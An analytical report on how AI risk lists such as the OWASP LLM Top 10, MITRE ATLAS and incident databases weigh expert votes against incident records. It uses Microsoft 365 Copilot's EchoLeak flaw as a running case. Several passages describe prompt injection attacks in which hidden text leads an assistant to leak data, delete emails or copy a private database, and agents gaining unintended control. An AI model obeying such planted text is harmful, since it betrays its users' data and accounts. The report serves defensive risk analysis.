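# Expert Judgment and Incident Data in the Making of AI Risk Taxonomies

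## What a risk list is and what it can be built from

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the harms that AI systems might cause, and the attacks they might face, into named categories such as unfair discrimination, overreliance and leaks of private data. Security teams use such lists to decide what to test, auditors to decide what to ask about, and regulators to make words like "harm" more specific. The lists have multiplied quickly. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five published after 2020, and extracted 1,725 risk descriptions from them.

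The evidence for the categories on these lists comes from expert judgment that something is dangerous or from records of it going wrong. Often both contributed, and it can take some research to find out which mattered more.

The origin of a category matters because people use risk lists as checklists. Slattery and colleagues' list has 24 lower-level categories, called subdomains, and they recommend that organizations go through them when reviewing a product's design. A reviewer can easily skip a danger that has no category, or one whose category has a misleading name. Frameworks also use the same name for different things. One uses "privacy" for concerns about a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, while another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance.

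### Risk, harm, incident and vulnerability

Slattery and colleagues follow the Society for Risk Analysis and define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI, so a risk can exist even if nothing has happened yet. Harm is the bad effect itself. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes categories for injury, financial loss, property damage, biased treatment and violations of rights, and leaves room for types of harm that nobody has encountered yet.

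An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though each database defines the term differently. The AI Incident Database is a public collection built largely from news reports. Its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), define an incident in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors do not check every claim. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 of these incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and extent of harm is unavoidable.

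Atherton and McGregor usually don't count an event as a "near harm" if a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of 38 countries, has drafted a stricter definition. According to techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024), it requires that the AI system led to harm, directly or indirectly. The OECD calls events that could lead to harm "hazards".

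A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. Public catalogs give known software flaws an identifier, most often a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and can list a flaw even if it has harmed no one. An AI example, from McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, is the finding that slight changes to a street sign can fool machine learning algorithms. They did not count this as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The AI Incident Database files such material as an "issue", a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The editors added this category because, two years after the database launched, reports that did not qualify as incidents had piled up in their review queue.

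### Four kinds of list

A plain taxonomy does not rank its categories by importance. The AI Risk Repository, maintained by a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. Its makers state that they could not capture how likely or severe each risk is, so the subdomains are not numbered by danger. The repository also contains a database, but its rows are risks described in published documents, not events.

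A ranking puts the categories of a taxonomy in order, so making one requires both a taxonomy and a rule for ordering it. The best-known rankings in this field are the Top 10 lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit community of software security specialists. OWASP's ordering has involved votes by contributors. The order can be wrong even if every category is a real danger.

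In a matrix, each column is a tactic, meaning a goal that an attacker pursues, and the entries beneath it are techniques for reaching that goal. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains the main example, ATLAS. One of its tactics is Reconnaissance, which MITRE describes as gathering information that an attacker can later use to choose and prepare a target. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) says that ATLAS also includes countermeasures, case studies and a filter for how mature each technique is. The layout suits defenders who want to follow an attack from stage to stage, but it has no natural place for harm without an attacker, such as bias in a hiring tool.

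Each entry in a database is a single event, as in the AI Incident Database, or a single flaw, as in the CVE catalog. The cases come first, and people assign categories to them afterwards, sometimes under several competing schemes. A database is the only one of these lists in which a reader can count cases, though the number of entries is a poor guide to how often something happens.

### Expert elicitation and records of events

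Expert elicitation means collecting judgments from selected people. The organizers may hold a vote, send out a survey or conduct interviews. They may also run a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Merging published lists, as Slattery and colleagues did, is an indirect form of elicitation, because those lists were largely the written judgment of earlier authors.

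Experts can identify dangers that no incident record contains. For example, one of the MIT subdomains is the welfare and rights of AI systems that might be sentient. The AI Incident Database could hardly have supplied that category, since its definition of an incident covers harm to people, property and the environment. But experts who read the same papers may repeat one another, so fifty votes may amount to far fewer than fifty independent opinions. They may also fear vivid dangers and overlook duller ones that do more damage.

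Records of events come mainly in two forms, vulnerability records and incident reports. Vulnerability records usually begin with a researcher or a vendor who finds a flaw. Incident reports reach public databases mostly through journalism, along with court filings and official notices. Both can produce categories when similar cases accumulate and somebody names the pattern. For instance, Atherton (2025) noted in *AI Incident Roundup* that in June and July 2025 the editors of the AI Incident Database added five incidents in which court filings reportedly contained case law that an AI tool had invented. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists finding risks that nobody had thought of among the uses of incident information. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, observe that many general taxonomies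 of AI risk grew out of the need to label incidents.

Records leave out harm that nobody reported. Atherton calls news coverage "a distorting lens" because it makes some harms look exceptional and others minor. Records also leave out harm that defenders prevented and harm that has not happened yet, which may be most of the harm from a new technology.

Expert judgment and incident data overlap. Editors use judgment to decide whether an event counts as an incident, and analysts use it to score a flaw's severity. Experts also read about incidents in the news, which can inform their judgments.

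### One flaw in four kinds of list

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. An outsider could get the assistant to disclose a company's internal data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May and said it had no evidence that attackers had exploited it, according to BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

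EchoLeak fits two subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, one for security vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them, and one for loss of privacy when a system leaks sensitive information. Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to span several domains. The repository classifies what could happen, so EchoLeak belongs in these subdomains whether or not it was an incident.

OWASP ranks classes of flaw, so someone has to decide which class a particular case belongs to. Information Security Buzz, a trade news site, made its own judgment, not an OWASP ruling, that EchoLeak fits three classes in OWASP's list for applications built on large language models. One is LLM01, prompt injection, in which a model follows text it is processing as if it were an instruction. OWASP can rank prompt injection first whether or not EchoLeak ever hurt anyone, so the question of whether it was an incident does not arise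 here either.

It is less certain whether ATLAS has a case study of EchoLeak. MITRE builds the matrix from attacks observed in the real world and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it, so an attack that researchers have only shown to work is eligible. The nearest confirmed entry, announced by the security research group Zenity Labs, covers a different attack on the same product, in which an outsider uses Copilot to hijack a financial transaction. If EchoLeak does have a case study, that would not mean that anybody suffered a loss. MITRE has also used the word "incidents" for discoveries by researchers, including a vulnerability in ChatGPT plugins, and in that loose sense EchoLeak would be an incident too.

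The databases differ more sharply. GCVE (2025), a public catalog, reproduces EchoLeak's vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711. The record dates from June 11, 2025, about five months after the discovery. It classifies the flaw as "injection", a category from general software security that is much older than AI assistants. An assessment added three days later lists exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total". Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Such a score rates what an attacker could do with the flaw, so it can be high even if nobody has exploited it.

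The AI Incident Database has copies of both the BleepingComputer and the Dark Reading articles on EchoLeak, but its editors probably classify them as issues rather than incidents. Atherton and McGregor's guide by default excludes demonstrations of a security flaw that led to no harm and no credible near harm. Atherton's list of the incidents added in June and July 2025, when EchoLeak became public, does not include it. The database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* page lists only incident 1218, a different case in which users could reportedly have Copilot summarize files without leaving an entry in the audit log, which shows who opened what.

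Microsoft reportedly rated the audit-log flaw in Incident 1218 "important", a step below EchoLeak's "critical", and gave it no CVE number. EchoLeak has a CVE number but apparently no incident number. The editors may have reasoned that customers' logs could already have been incomplete even without an attack, whereas EchoLeak, as far as anyone knows, caused no actual damage. Someone who counted only CVE records, or only incidents, would have missed one of these two flaws.

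The OECD runs its own monitor, which labels each entry as an incident or a hazard. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) appears to concern the same audit-log flaw. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) concerns a later flaw that resembles EchoLeak. The security company Varonis discovered this later flaw, and Microsoft patched it. The monitor can thus include flaws that researchers find, and it could list EchoLeak as a hazard even on the strict view that an incident requires harm.

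Aim Labs, which found EchoLeak, proposed "LLM Scope Violation" as a class for flaws that cause a language model to leak privileged internal data, BleepingComputer reported, while the CVE record kept to the existing class of injection. A single documented flaw was enough for its finders to propose a category, but a proposal enters a list only when the people who maintain that list accept it. The question for each of the main lists is therefore which source creates the categories, expert judgment or recorded events, and which only ranks categories that people had already named. Revisions are part of the evidence, though only some of them reflect a better understanding of the danger. A new version may add a category, drop one or move one up several places because the threat changed, because the data improved, or because different people voted and preferred different words.

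## How OWASP ranked risks before 2026

OWASP's lists for AI copy the format of its older list for web applications. Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP, wrote the first web list in 2001, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an O'Reilly book chapter by Steve Wilson, who started the list for language models. The web list reached its eighth edition in 2025. OWASP ranks most of its categories using test results, so it is useful to compare the AI lists with it.

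### Test data and the incidence rate

OWASP builds its web list on the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's dictionary of types of software flaw. A CWE number identifies a kind of flaw, such as storing sensitive information as readable text, rather than a single flaw as a CVE number does. The dictionary had 968 entries when the list's 2025 edition came out. OWASP had test data on 589 of them and sorted 248 into its ten categories, with at most 40 in any one category.

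The sorting took several months, and the team wrote that it "could have continued for additional months". Where possible, they grouped flaws by root cause, such as faulty cryptography, rather than by symptom, such as exposed data. So even in OWASP's most data-driven list, people defined the categories, and test data helped to rank them.

For each type of flaw, OWASP asked contributors how many applications they had tested in a given year and how many of those had at least one instance of it. The second number divided by the first is the incidence rate:

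incidence rate = applications with at least one instance ÷ applications tested

OWASP ignores how often a flaw occurs within one application. An application with four instances of a flaw counts the same as one with 4,000, partly because automated tools report every instance separately while human testers tend to record a flaw only once.

Suppose testers examine ten applications. Flaw A occurs 600 times in one of them, and flaw B occurs once in each of six. A raw count puts A ahead by 600 to 6, but the incidence rate is 10% for A and 60% for B. A developer who wants to know what to look for in a new application should worry more about B. The next year, testers examine twenty applications and find B in nine. The number of affected applications has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 60% to 45%. Someone who didn't know how many applications the testers had examined would conclude that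 B was spreading.

The web list uses the number of applications tested as its denominator, which gives it a measure of exposure. For the 2025 edition, contributors supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications. These are not a random sample. Several of the named contributors, such as Veracode and Bugcrowd, sell security testing, so software that nobody pays to test is probably underrepresented. In its data plan, OWASP also asks contributors whether they tested the same application more than once, since retests could distort the rate. The rate measures flaws rather than the harm they cause.

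Besides incidence, OWASP's ranking takes into account how easy each type of flaw is to exploit and how much technical damage it can do. OWASP estimates both using severity scores from about 175,000 CVE records. This is probably why the order does not follow the incidence rates. Broken Access Control, which covers users accessing things they should not, ranks first with an average incidence of 3.73%, and Security Misconfiguration ranks second with 3.00%. Cryptographic Failures ranks fourth, even though its rate of 3.80% is higher than either.

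The severity scores also add noise. Between versions 2 and 3 of the scoring system, average impact scores rose by almost 1.5 points and exploitability scores fell by nearly half a point. OWASP averages the scores from the two versions, weighted by how many records have each, so a category of mostly recent flaws can look more damaging than a category of older ones even when it isn't. In 2021, one category, Vulnerable and Outdated Components, had no matching CVE records, so OWASP gave it a default score of 5.0 for both exploitability and impact.

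### Why OWASP kept a survey

OWASP fills eight of the ten places from the test data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. It uses the survey because test data describe the past. Before a new weakness appears in the data, researchers have to notice it and work out how to test for it, and toolmakers have to build the test into their products and run it on many applications. OWASP says that this can take weeks to years, and that testers may never be able to measure some risks reliably. Failures of logging and alerting, where a system does not record an attack or raise an alarm about it, are hard to test for, and practitioners voted them onto the list in both 2021 and 2025.

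Software Supply Chain Failures covers compromised components and the systems developers use to build software. It had the fewest occurrences of any category in the 2025 data, but it had the highest average scores for exploitability and impact, and survey respondents voted for it overwhelmingly. OWASP placed it third and attributed the low count to the difficulty of testing. That explanation is plausible, but it is a judgment, because the count would also be low if such failures were rare.

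In the 2021 survey, respondents' first choice was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Testers had looked for this flaw more than for the average one and still found relatively little of it, so a lack of testing cannot explain the gap between the vote and the data. OWASP ranked it tenth, then merged it into Broken Access Control in 2025. The merger does not show whether practitioners had seen a real threat early or overrated it, because OWASP was also reorganizing its categories by root cause.

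The survey is small compared with the test data. It had 221 respondents for the 2025 edition, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. OWASP also added a section, outside the ten, about developers who trust AI-generated code too readily. Tanya Janca, a lead author of the list, says in the same article that the team had no data showing that such code was causing significantly more risk than human-written code. The team added the section because of community feedback and professional experience.

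### The first list for language models

Wilson, then chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security, began the language model list alone in the spring of 2023. He collected research papers and blog posts and summarized them with ChatGPT. Then he gave ChatGPT a few examples from the web list and asked for a draft in the same format. He sent the result to Williams without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it, and Williams encouraged him to continue. OWASP approved the project in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*.

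A large group then reworked the draft. Version 1.0 came out in August 2023, and version 1.1 followed in October with the same ten categories. Version 1.1 (OWASP, 2023) describes a team of nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of whom contributed actively. The team brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut these to ten through "multiple rounds of voting". Smaller teams then checked each entry and opened it to public review.

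Accounts of the numbers differ slightly. Security Affairs' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* gives more than 130 active contributors, and Infosecurity Magazine gives more than 45 proposed vulnerabilities. These differences matter less than the fact that OWASP's document does not give the number of rounds, the number of voters or the vote totals. "Nearly 500 experts" is the size of the team, not the number of votes for prompt injection.

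John Sotiropoulos, one of the project's core members, told Infosecurity Magazine that the team judged how critical each risk was by how sophisticated the vulnerability was and how relevant it was to the way people use language models. Prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use. Insecure Plugin Design came seventh because it affects only applications with plugins, the add-ons that let a model use other software. This argument about exposure is sensible, but Sotiropoulos offered no figures for how many applications used plugins or how many had been attacked through them.

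In an interview that Mello reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, Wilson said the team hoped to make the list comparable to OWASP's data-driven ones, but that CVE descriptions were poorly suited to the risks they were seeing. He compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. An application either allows SQL injection or does not, but every language model takes in untrusted text, so Wilson thought the questions were how vulnerable an application is and in what ways.

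Wilson's point is also a problem for the incidence rate. If almost every application is open to prompt injection to some degree, the share with "at least one instance" will be close to 100%, which is little help in ranking prompt injection. Testers would need a stricter measure, such as the share of applications from which a standard set of attacks can extract private data. CVE records are still of some use. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that applications built on language models also contain traditional weaknesses that the CVE system can identify, and EchoLeak later received a CVE number.

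### How OWASP made the 2025 edition

Work on the next edition began with a survey that drew more than 100 responses. About three quarters came from newcomers to the project or from followers who were becoming active in it. Data privacy was the leading concern, and Wilson was surprised that security specialists also wanted advice on safety and bias. According to Wilson, many of the interested companies were AI security startups. Their staff probably know the attacks well, but they also have a commercial reason to consider those attacks important.

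In its April 2024 roadmap, OWASP planned to hold a vote on the old categories, call for new ones and hold a vote on those. The team would then merge and select entries, analyze data and hold a vote on the ranking. By June there were 34 candidates, according to OWASP's newsletter that month. Three were rewrites of existing entries. Others, such as deepfakes and AI-assisted social engineering, were more about what criminals do with AI than about flaws in an application. Several overlapped, with two about autonomous agents, two about excessive use of computing resources and two about leaks of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives to a model.

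The candidate risks involving system prompts did well in the vote, but OWASP's July 2024 newsletter suggested dividing them among three existing categories: prompt injection, insecure output handling and sensitive information disclosure. The final list gave them their own category. The votes and the attacks were consistent with either choice. The 2023 document had already described an attacker getting a model to repeat its system prompt, as an example of prompt injection.

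By September the team had merged the candidates into 13 entries. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), a project page from late that month, listed nine categories carried over from 2023 in some form, including Insecure Plugin Design, which was labeled "DEPRECATE". It also listed four new ones: backdoor attacks, insecure design, system prompt leakage and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question.

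In its October 2024 newsletter, OWASP then asked members to choose ten of 12 candidates. The 12 were probably the eight remaining old categories and the four new ones, because the final list consists of those eight plus two of the four. If so, the last public vote removed only backdoor attacks and insecure design. The organizers had already decided what to do with the plugin category and done most of the merging.

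A ballot of this kind is also an imprecise way to rank risks. If every voter includes both prompt injection and misinformation, the two tie, even if they all think one is far more dangerous. OWASP's November 2024 announcement mentions brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals, but includes no vote totals or explanation of how the votes became ranks.

The voters were not independent judges either. Krishna Sankar, who edited OWASP's newsletter and led work on the RAG entry, asked readers in the September 2024 issue to vote for that entry, calling the request a "shameless plug". This was not improper in a volunteer project, and the entry may well have deserved its place, but votes won by a campaign are weaker evidence of a risk's importance.

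OWASP also collected data in 2024, and wrote in its July newsletter that contributed data would "form the basis for v2". But in its public explanations of the new list, OWASP used recorded events as examples, not as measurements. It justified the system prompt category by citing real-world exploits and strong demand from the community. It wrote the RAG entry, which became Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, in response to requests for guidance on a method that had become common. Such requests are a good reason to write guidance, but they are only indirect evidence of danger.

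Wilson gave a better reason for moving supply chain risks from fifth place to third. In *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, he told Infosecurity Magazine that these risks had been mostly theoretical when the first list appeared, but that people had since seen concrete cases of poisoned models and tainted datasets. He also cited repeated incidents in which models exposed sensitive information, a category that rose from sixth place to second. These cases show that both dangers are real, but not that either is more common than misinformation, which stayed in ninth place, because Wilson didn't say how many cases there were or how many applications they were drawn from.

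### What became of the 2023 categories

OWASP (2024) published the 2025 edition on November 17, 2024. It includes at least some material from each of the ten 2023 categories, though two no longer have their own entries.

| 2023 category and rank | 2025 category and rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection (1) | Prompt Injection (1) | Kept |
| Insecure Output Handling (2) | Improper Output Handling (5) | Renamed |
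| Training Data Poisoning (3) | Data and Model Poisoning (4) | Renamed and widened |
| Model Denial of Service (4) | Unbounded Consumption (10) | Renamed and widened to include unexpected costs |
| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (5) | Supply Chain (3) | Kept, with a shorter name |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure (6) | Sensitive Information Disclosure (2) | Kept |
| Insecure Plugin Design (7) | No entry of its own | Absorbed, probably by Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling |
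| Excessive Agency (8) | Excessive Agency (6) | Widened |
| Overreliance (9) | Misinformation (9) | Renamed, with the focus moved from the user's trust to the false output |
| Model Theft (10) | No entry of its own | Partly absorbed by Unbounded Consumption |
| None | System Prompt Leakage (7) | New as a category |
| None | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (8) | New as a category |

Excessive Agency was already on OWASP's 2023 list as LLM08, defined as harm from giving a model too much functionality, permission or autonomy. In announcing the 2025 edition, OWASP said that the entry "has been expanded" because developers were building more systems that act with little human oversight. Secondary accounts can give the impression that the entry was new in 2025. The Cyber Panel (2025), for example, presents it as an emphasis of the updated list.

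Some of the renaming had little to do with danger. The project page from September 2024 criticizes the "nonsensical manner" of some names and says that names should describe a vulnerability without words like "insecure". That probably explains the change from Insecure to Improper Output Handling, though "improper" is little better by that standard. Overreliance had a more substantial problem. A rewrite among the June candidates objected to the entry's tying overreliance to hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Either can occur without the other, because overreliance need not cause hallucination and people may not believe what a model makes up.

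OWASP's 2023 list had a category called Model Theft, which covered unauthorized access to a model as well as copying or removing it. In the 2025 list, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes theft by cloning a model's behavior, which fits with other kinds of excessive use because the attacker sends the model a great many queries. But someone who breaks into a server and copies the model's files may need no queries at all, so a company that uses the 2025 list as a checklist could overlook a danger that the 2023 list explicitly included.

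In OWASP's November 2024 newsletter, Wilson said that some overlap between categories had never bothered him, and that the document was meant to get people thinking about risks and not to be a "mutually exclusive taxonomy". Overlap is reasonable in a document that aims to raise awareness, but it makes the list awkward for counting attacks, because two analysts could assign the same attack to different categories and both be right.

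### A separate list for agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and often use other software, were already hard to fit into the main list in 2024. The July newsletter reported that agents were becoming more important and had their own discussion channel. It argued that they change an application from something close to a single server answering requests into a system with many interacting parts. An attacker can then exploit the agent's surroundings or its ability to adapt, and human supervision becomes harder to scale.

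Two of the 34 candidates dealt with these problems. Vulnerable Autonomous Agents included tampering with an agent's internal state, and Agent Autonomy Escalation was about agents that gain more control than anyone intended. Neither became a category in the 2025 edition. OWASP widened Excessive Agency instead.

In December 2025 the project published a second list of ten risk categories for agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. One likely reason is that agents can fail in ways that have no equivalent in a single exchange with a model. For instance, an agent might save a false instruction in its memory and act on it days later, or pass it on to another agent. A second list also let OWASP name such risks without removing categories that still mattered for simpler applications.

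The main list and the agent list still overlap. Excessive Agency remains in the main list's 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP (2026) announced that edition in September 2026. The 2023 document described a web page whose hidden text led an assistant to delete a user's emails, and classified this as prompt injection. In 2026, an analyst could reasonably put the same case under prompt injection, Excessive Agency or an entry in the agent list.

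## How the 2026 OWASP list weighed votes against incidents

OWASP (2026) posted the third edition of its list of risks for language model applications on August 3, 2026. Earlier editions ranked the risks by vote. This time the project also counted recorded incidents. Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs that the project did so because it finally had enough data for incidents to "really weigh into the decision making".

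### From 7,714 records to a quarter of the ranking

According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built programs to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail to be sorted. In the final ranking, the community's vote counts for 75% and the sorted records for 25%.

OWASP calls all of these records incidents, so EchoLeak, a flaw that apparently nobody exploited, may count as much as a real data theft if the corpus includes it. Probably only part of the corpus shows what has caused real-world harm, although Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the incident data show this.

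It is hard to tell how much weight the 2026 list gave to votes and how much to incident records. OWASP's summary page and its September announcement do not give the names of the databases, the number of records from each, the number of voters, the accuracy of the classifiers or the formula that combined votes with records. These details are also missing from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the OWASP document at length, and from a close paraphrase by the software company Respan. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* mentions a source repository for the list, where such details would belong.

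The classifiers' accuracy matters most for small categories. Suppose 2,000 records describe data leaks and 100 describe prompt injection. If the classifiers mislabel 5% of the leaks as prompt injection, they double the prompt injection count, even though they sorted nearly all the records correctly.

The 1,075 records that OWASP set aside could also matter. The sorted records average about 664 for each of the ten categories, so the unsorted group is larger than an average category. Leaving it out does no harm if it resembles the sorted records, but short records may tend to describe particular kinds of event, such as a leak whose cause nobody explained.

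### What moved

| Category in 2026 | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote compared with records, where accounts describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the records |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Accounts conflict |
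| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top in the records |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | |

Although eight of the ten categories changed rank, the reshuffle was smaller than it looks. Apart from Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption, Misinformation and Improper Output Handling, the categories kept the same order relative to one another in both editions. Supply Chain, for instance, fell one place only because Excessive Agency passed it.

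Excessive Agency is the best evidence in this edition that the experts foresaw a risk. It had been on the list since 2023. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications at that time were chat interfaces or simple tools. By 2026, agents with memory, file access and permission to act had become normal. In a column on the new list, the Japanese company NTT Data Intellilink (2026) points out that OWASP added little to the text of this entry as it moved up the list, and concludes that a danger people had already anticipated had now appeared in the real world.

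Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objected to the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave an organization less secure. His argument concerns the remedy, and even if he is right, agents with too many permissions may still be doing the damage that put the category third.

Commentators disagree about why Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway computing use and costs, rose four places. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise to the vote, while Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes it to the incident data. The vote and the data may each have contributed. The category's separate ranks in the vote and in the incident data would settle the question.

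### How prompt injection kept first place

Voters ranked prompt injection first. It would not have made the top ten by incident count alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The newsletter Rock Cyber Musings ranks it twelfth by that measure. The newsletter shares its name with RockCyber, the company founded by Rock Lambros, who led the edition with Wilson, so this figure may well come from inside the project.

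The simplest way to combine the two rankings would be a weighted average:

combined rank = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the records

For example, a category that came first in the vote and twelfth in the records would score 0.75 + 3, or 3.75. A category that came second in both would score 2.0 and take first place. For prompt injection to stay ahead of the second category, the vote would need about 91% of the weight.

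The problem remains even if prompt injection ranked eleventh in the records rather than twelfth. Because this formula counts one place in the vote as much as three places in the records, prompt injection could beat the voters' second choice only if that category ranked ninth or lower in the records. Sensitive Information Disclosure finished second overall, with similar ranks in the vote and the records, so it probably ranked near the top of both and would have come first under this formula.

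OWASP therefore probably did not average ranks. It may have averaged scores, which show how far ahead a category is. Suppose prompt injection scores 95 out of 100 in the vote and 2 in the incident records, while a rival category scores 60 and 40. With weights of 75% for the vote and 25% for the records, the totals are 71.75 and 55, so prompt injection wins. If the rival scores 85 in the vote, its total rises to 73.75 and prompt injection loses. Prompt injection stays first only if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the records.

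OWASP may instead have sorted the entries into tiers. According to ReversingLabs, the project leads wrote that a quarter of the weight can shift an entry by a tier when perception and evidence are far apart. Prompt injection might have lost points and still stayed in the top tier, though OWASP would then have needed another rule for ordering the entries within it.

The most likely explanation is that OWASP used scores and prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin, though only the formula could confirm this. The editors could also have overruled the numbers. Invicti calls OWASP's explanation for the low incident count the main reason prompt injection kept the top spot, which suggests a deliberate decision. But ReversingLabs reports that the balance between votes and records determines every final rank, which leaves no room for an exception.

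If OWASP did use scores, and didn't first put them on the same scale as the records, the records may have had much less than a quarter of the influence. Suppose the voters' scores range from 20 to 95 and each category's share of the records from 1% to 25%. After weighting, two categories could differ by up to about 56 points on the vote but only 6 on the records, which would give the records roughly a tenth of the influence.

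### Why misinformation did better in the records

Misinformation had the widest gap between vote and records, according to Invicti. The records raised its rank. A weighted average of the two ranks would give about the result OWASP got, because a category ranked tenth in the vote and first in the records would score 7.75, and misinformation finished seventh. Its rise from ninth place in 2025 does not measure the effect of the records, because the voters may also have changed their minds. Measuring that effect would require knowing where the 2026 vote alone would have placed misinformation.

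Mend.io thinks practitioners underrate misinformation because they usually look for attackers, and a model can be wrong without one. Invicti thinks practitioners are judging the risk by how people used language models in the past. A wrong answer in a chat window may only mislead its reader, but an agent can act on it. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it.

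These explanations assume that the voters were wrong, but they may have been right. An incident count gives an invented legal citation the same weight as the theft of a million medical files, so voters could reasonably have considered misinformation common but minor. Misinformation is also easy to notice, since a judge who looks up a citation can discover that the case does not exist, and a reporter can write about it.

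The choice of databases also affects the result. A wrong answer rarely gets a CVE number, so most of the misinformation records probably came from the harm database. If OWASP had used fewer vulnerability records, misinformation would have made up a larger share of the total, even if the same incidents had occurred. The classifiers may also have included deepfake scams, in which a person uses AI to deceive someone on purpose, whereas OWASP's entry is about false output that seems credible enough for people or software to act on.

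### The defense effect and its rivals

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the document's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the danger is high, and the count is low because companies spend money on preventing attacks.

If this is right, companies should log many attempts and few successes, and attacks should succeed more often against weakly defended applications than against well-defended ones of the same kind. Attacks hidden in images and audio, which Invicti describes as mostly undefended, should succeed more often than attacks in plain text. None of the accounts of the list mentions such a comparison.

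The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the project's view of the defenses. According to HackerDNA, OWASP's guidance concedes that there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. Defenses this weak would be unlikely to keep the most serious risk out of the top ten. Both views can hold if defenders mostly limit the damage. A model may obey a hidden instruction but lack the permissions to do anything harmful, which leaves little to report.

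Defense should also affect the two types of database differently. It should reduce the number of harmful events but increase the number of vulnerability records, because people who look hard for flaws find more of them. OWASP's corpus contains both types, so heavy defense does not obviously lead to a low total.

The classifiers may instead have filed attacks under their consequences. Eric (2026), who writes about AI security on the Taiwanese site iThome, describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the ten categories in three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system, the middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the center contains the final harm, so a single attack can pass through all three.

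In a case that NTT Data Intellilink quotes from the list, an attacker plants text in a support ticket or another channel that the company trusts. An employee's AI assistant reads the text and uses the employee's access to copy a private database. A classifier could reasonably label this as prompt injection, Excessive Agency or Sensitive Information Disclosure. If each record gets only one label and the report is mostly about the stolen data, the count for prompt injection will be too low and the counts for the other two will be higher. The vote and the records agreed on those two categories, so some of that agreement could come from the same labeling problem as the disagreement.

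Victims may also fail to notice an attack, because the instructions can be invisible to a human reader and the assistant may return a normal answer while it sends data elsewhere. Some flaws may never get a CVE number, since a company can fix its own online service without requesting one, as Microsoft reportedly did with the Copilot audit-log flaw. Finally, practitioners may overrate prompt injection, since criminals who can steal a password may have little use for it.

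| Explanation for the low count | Evidence that would support it |
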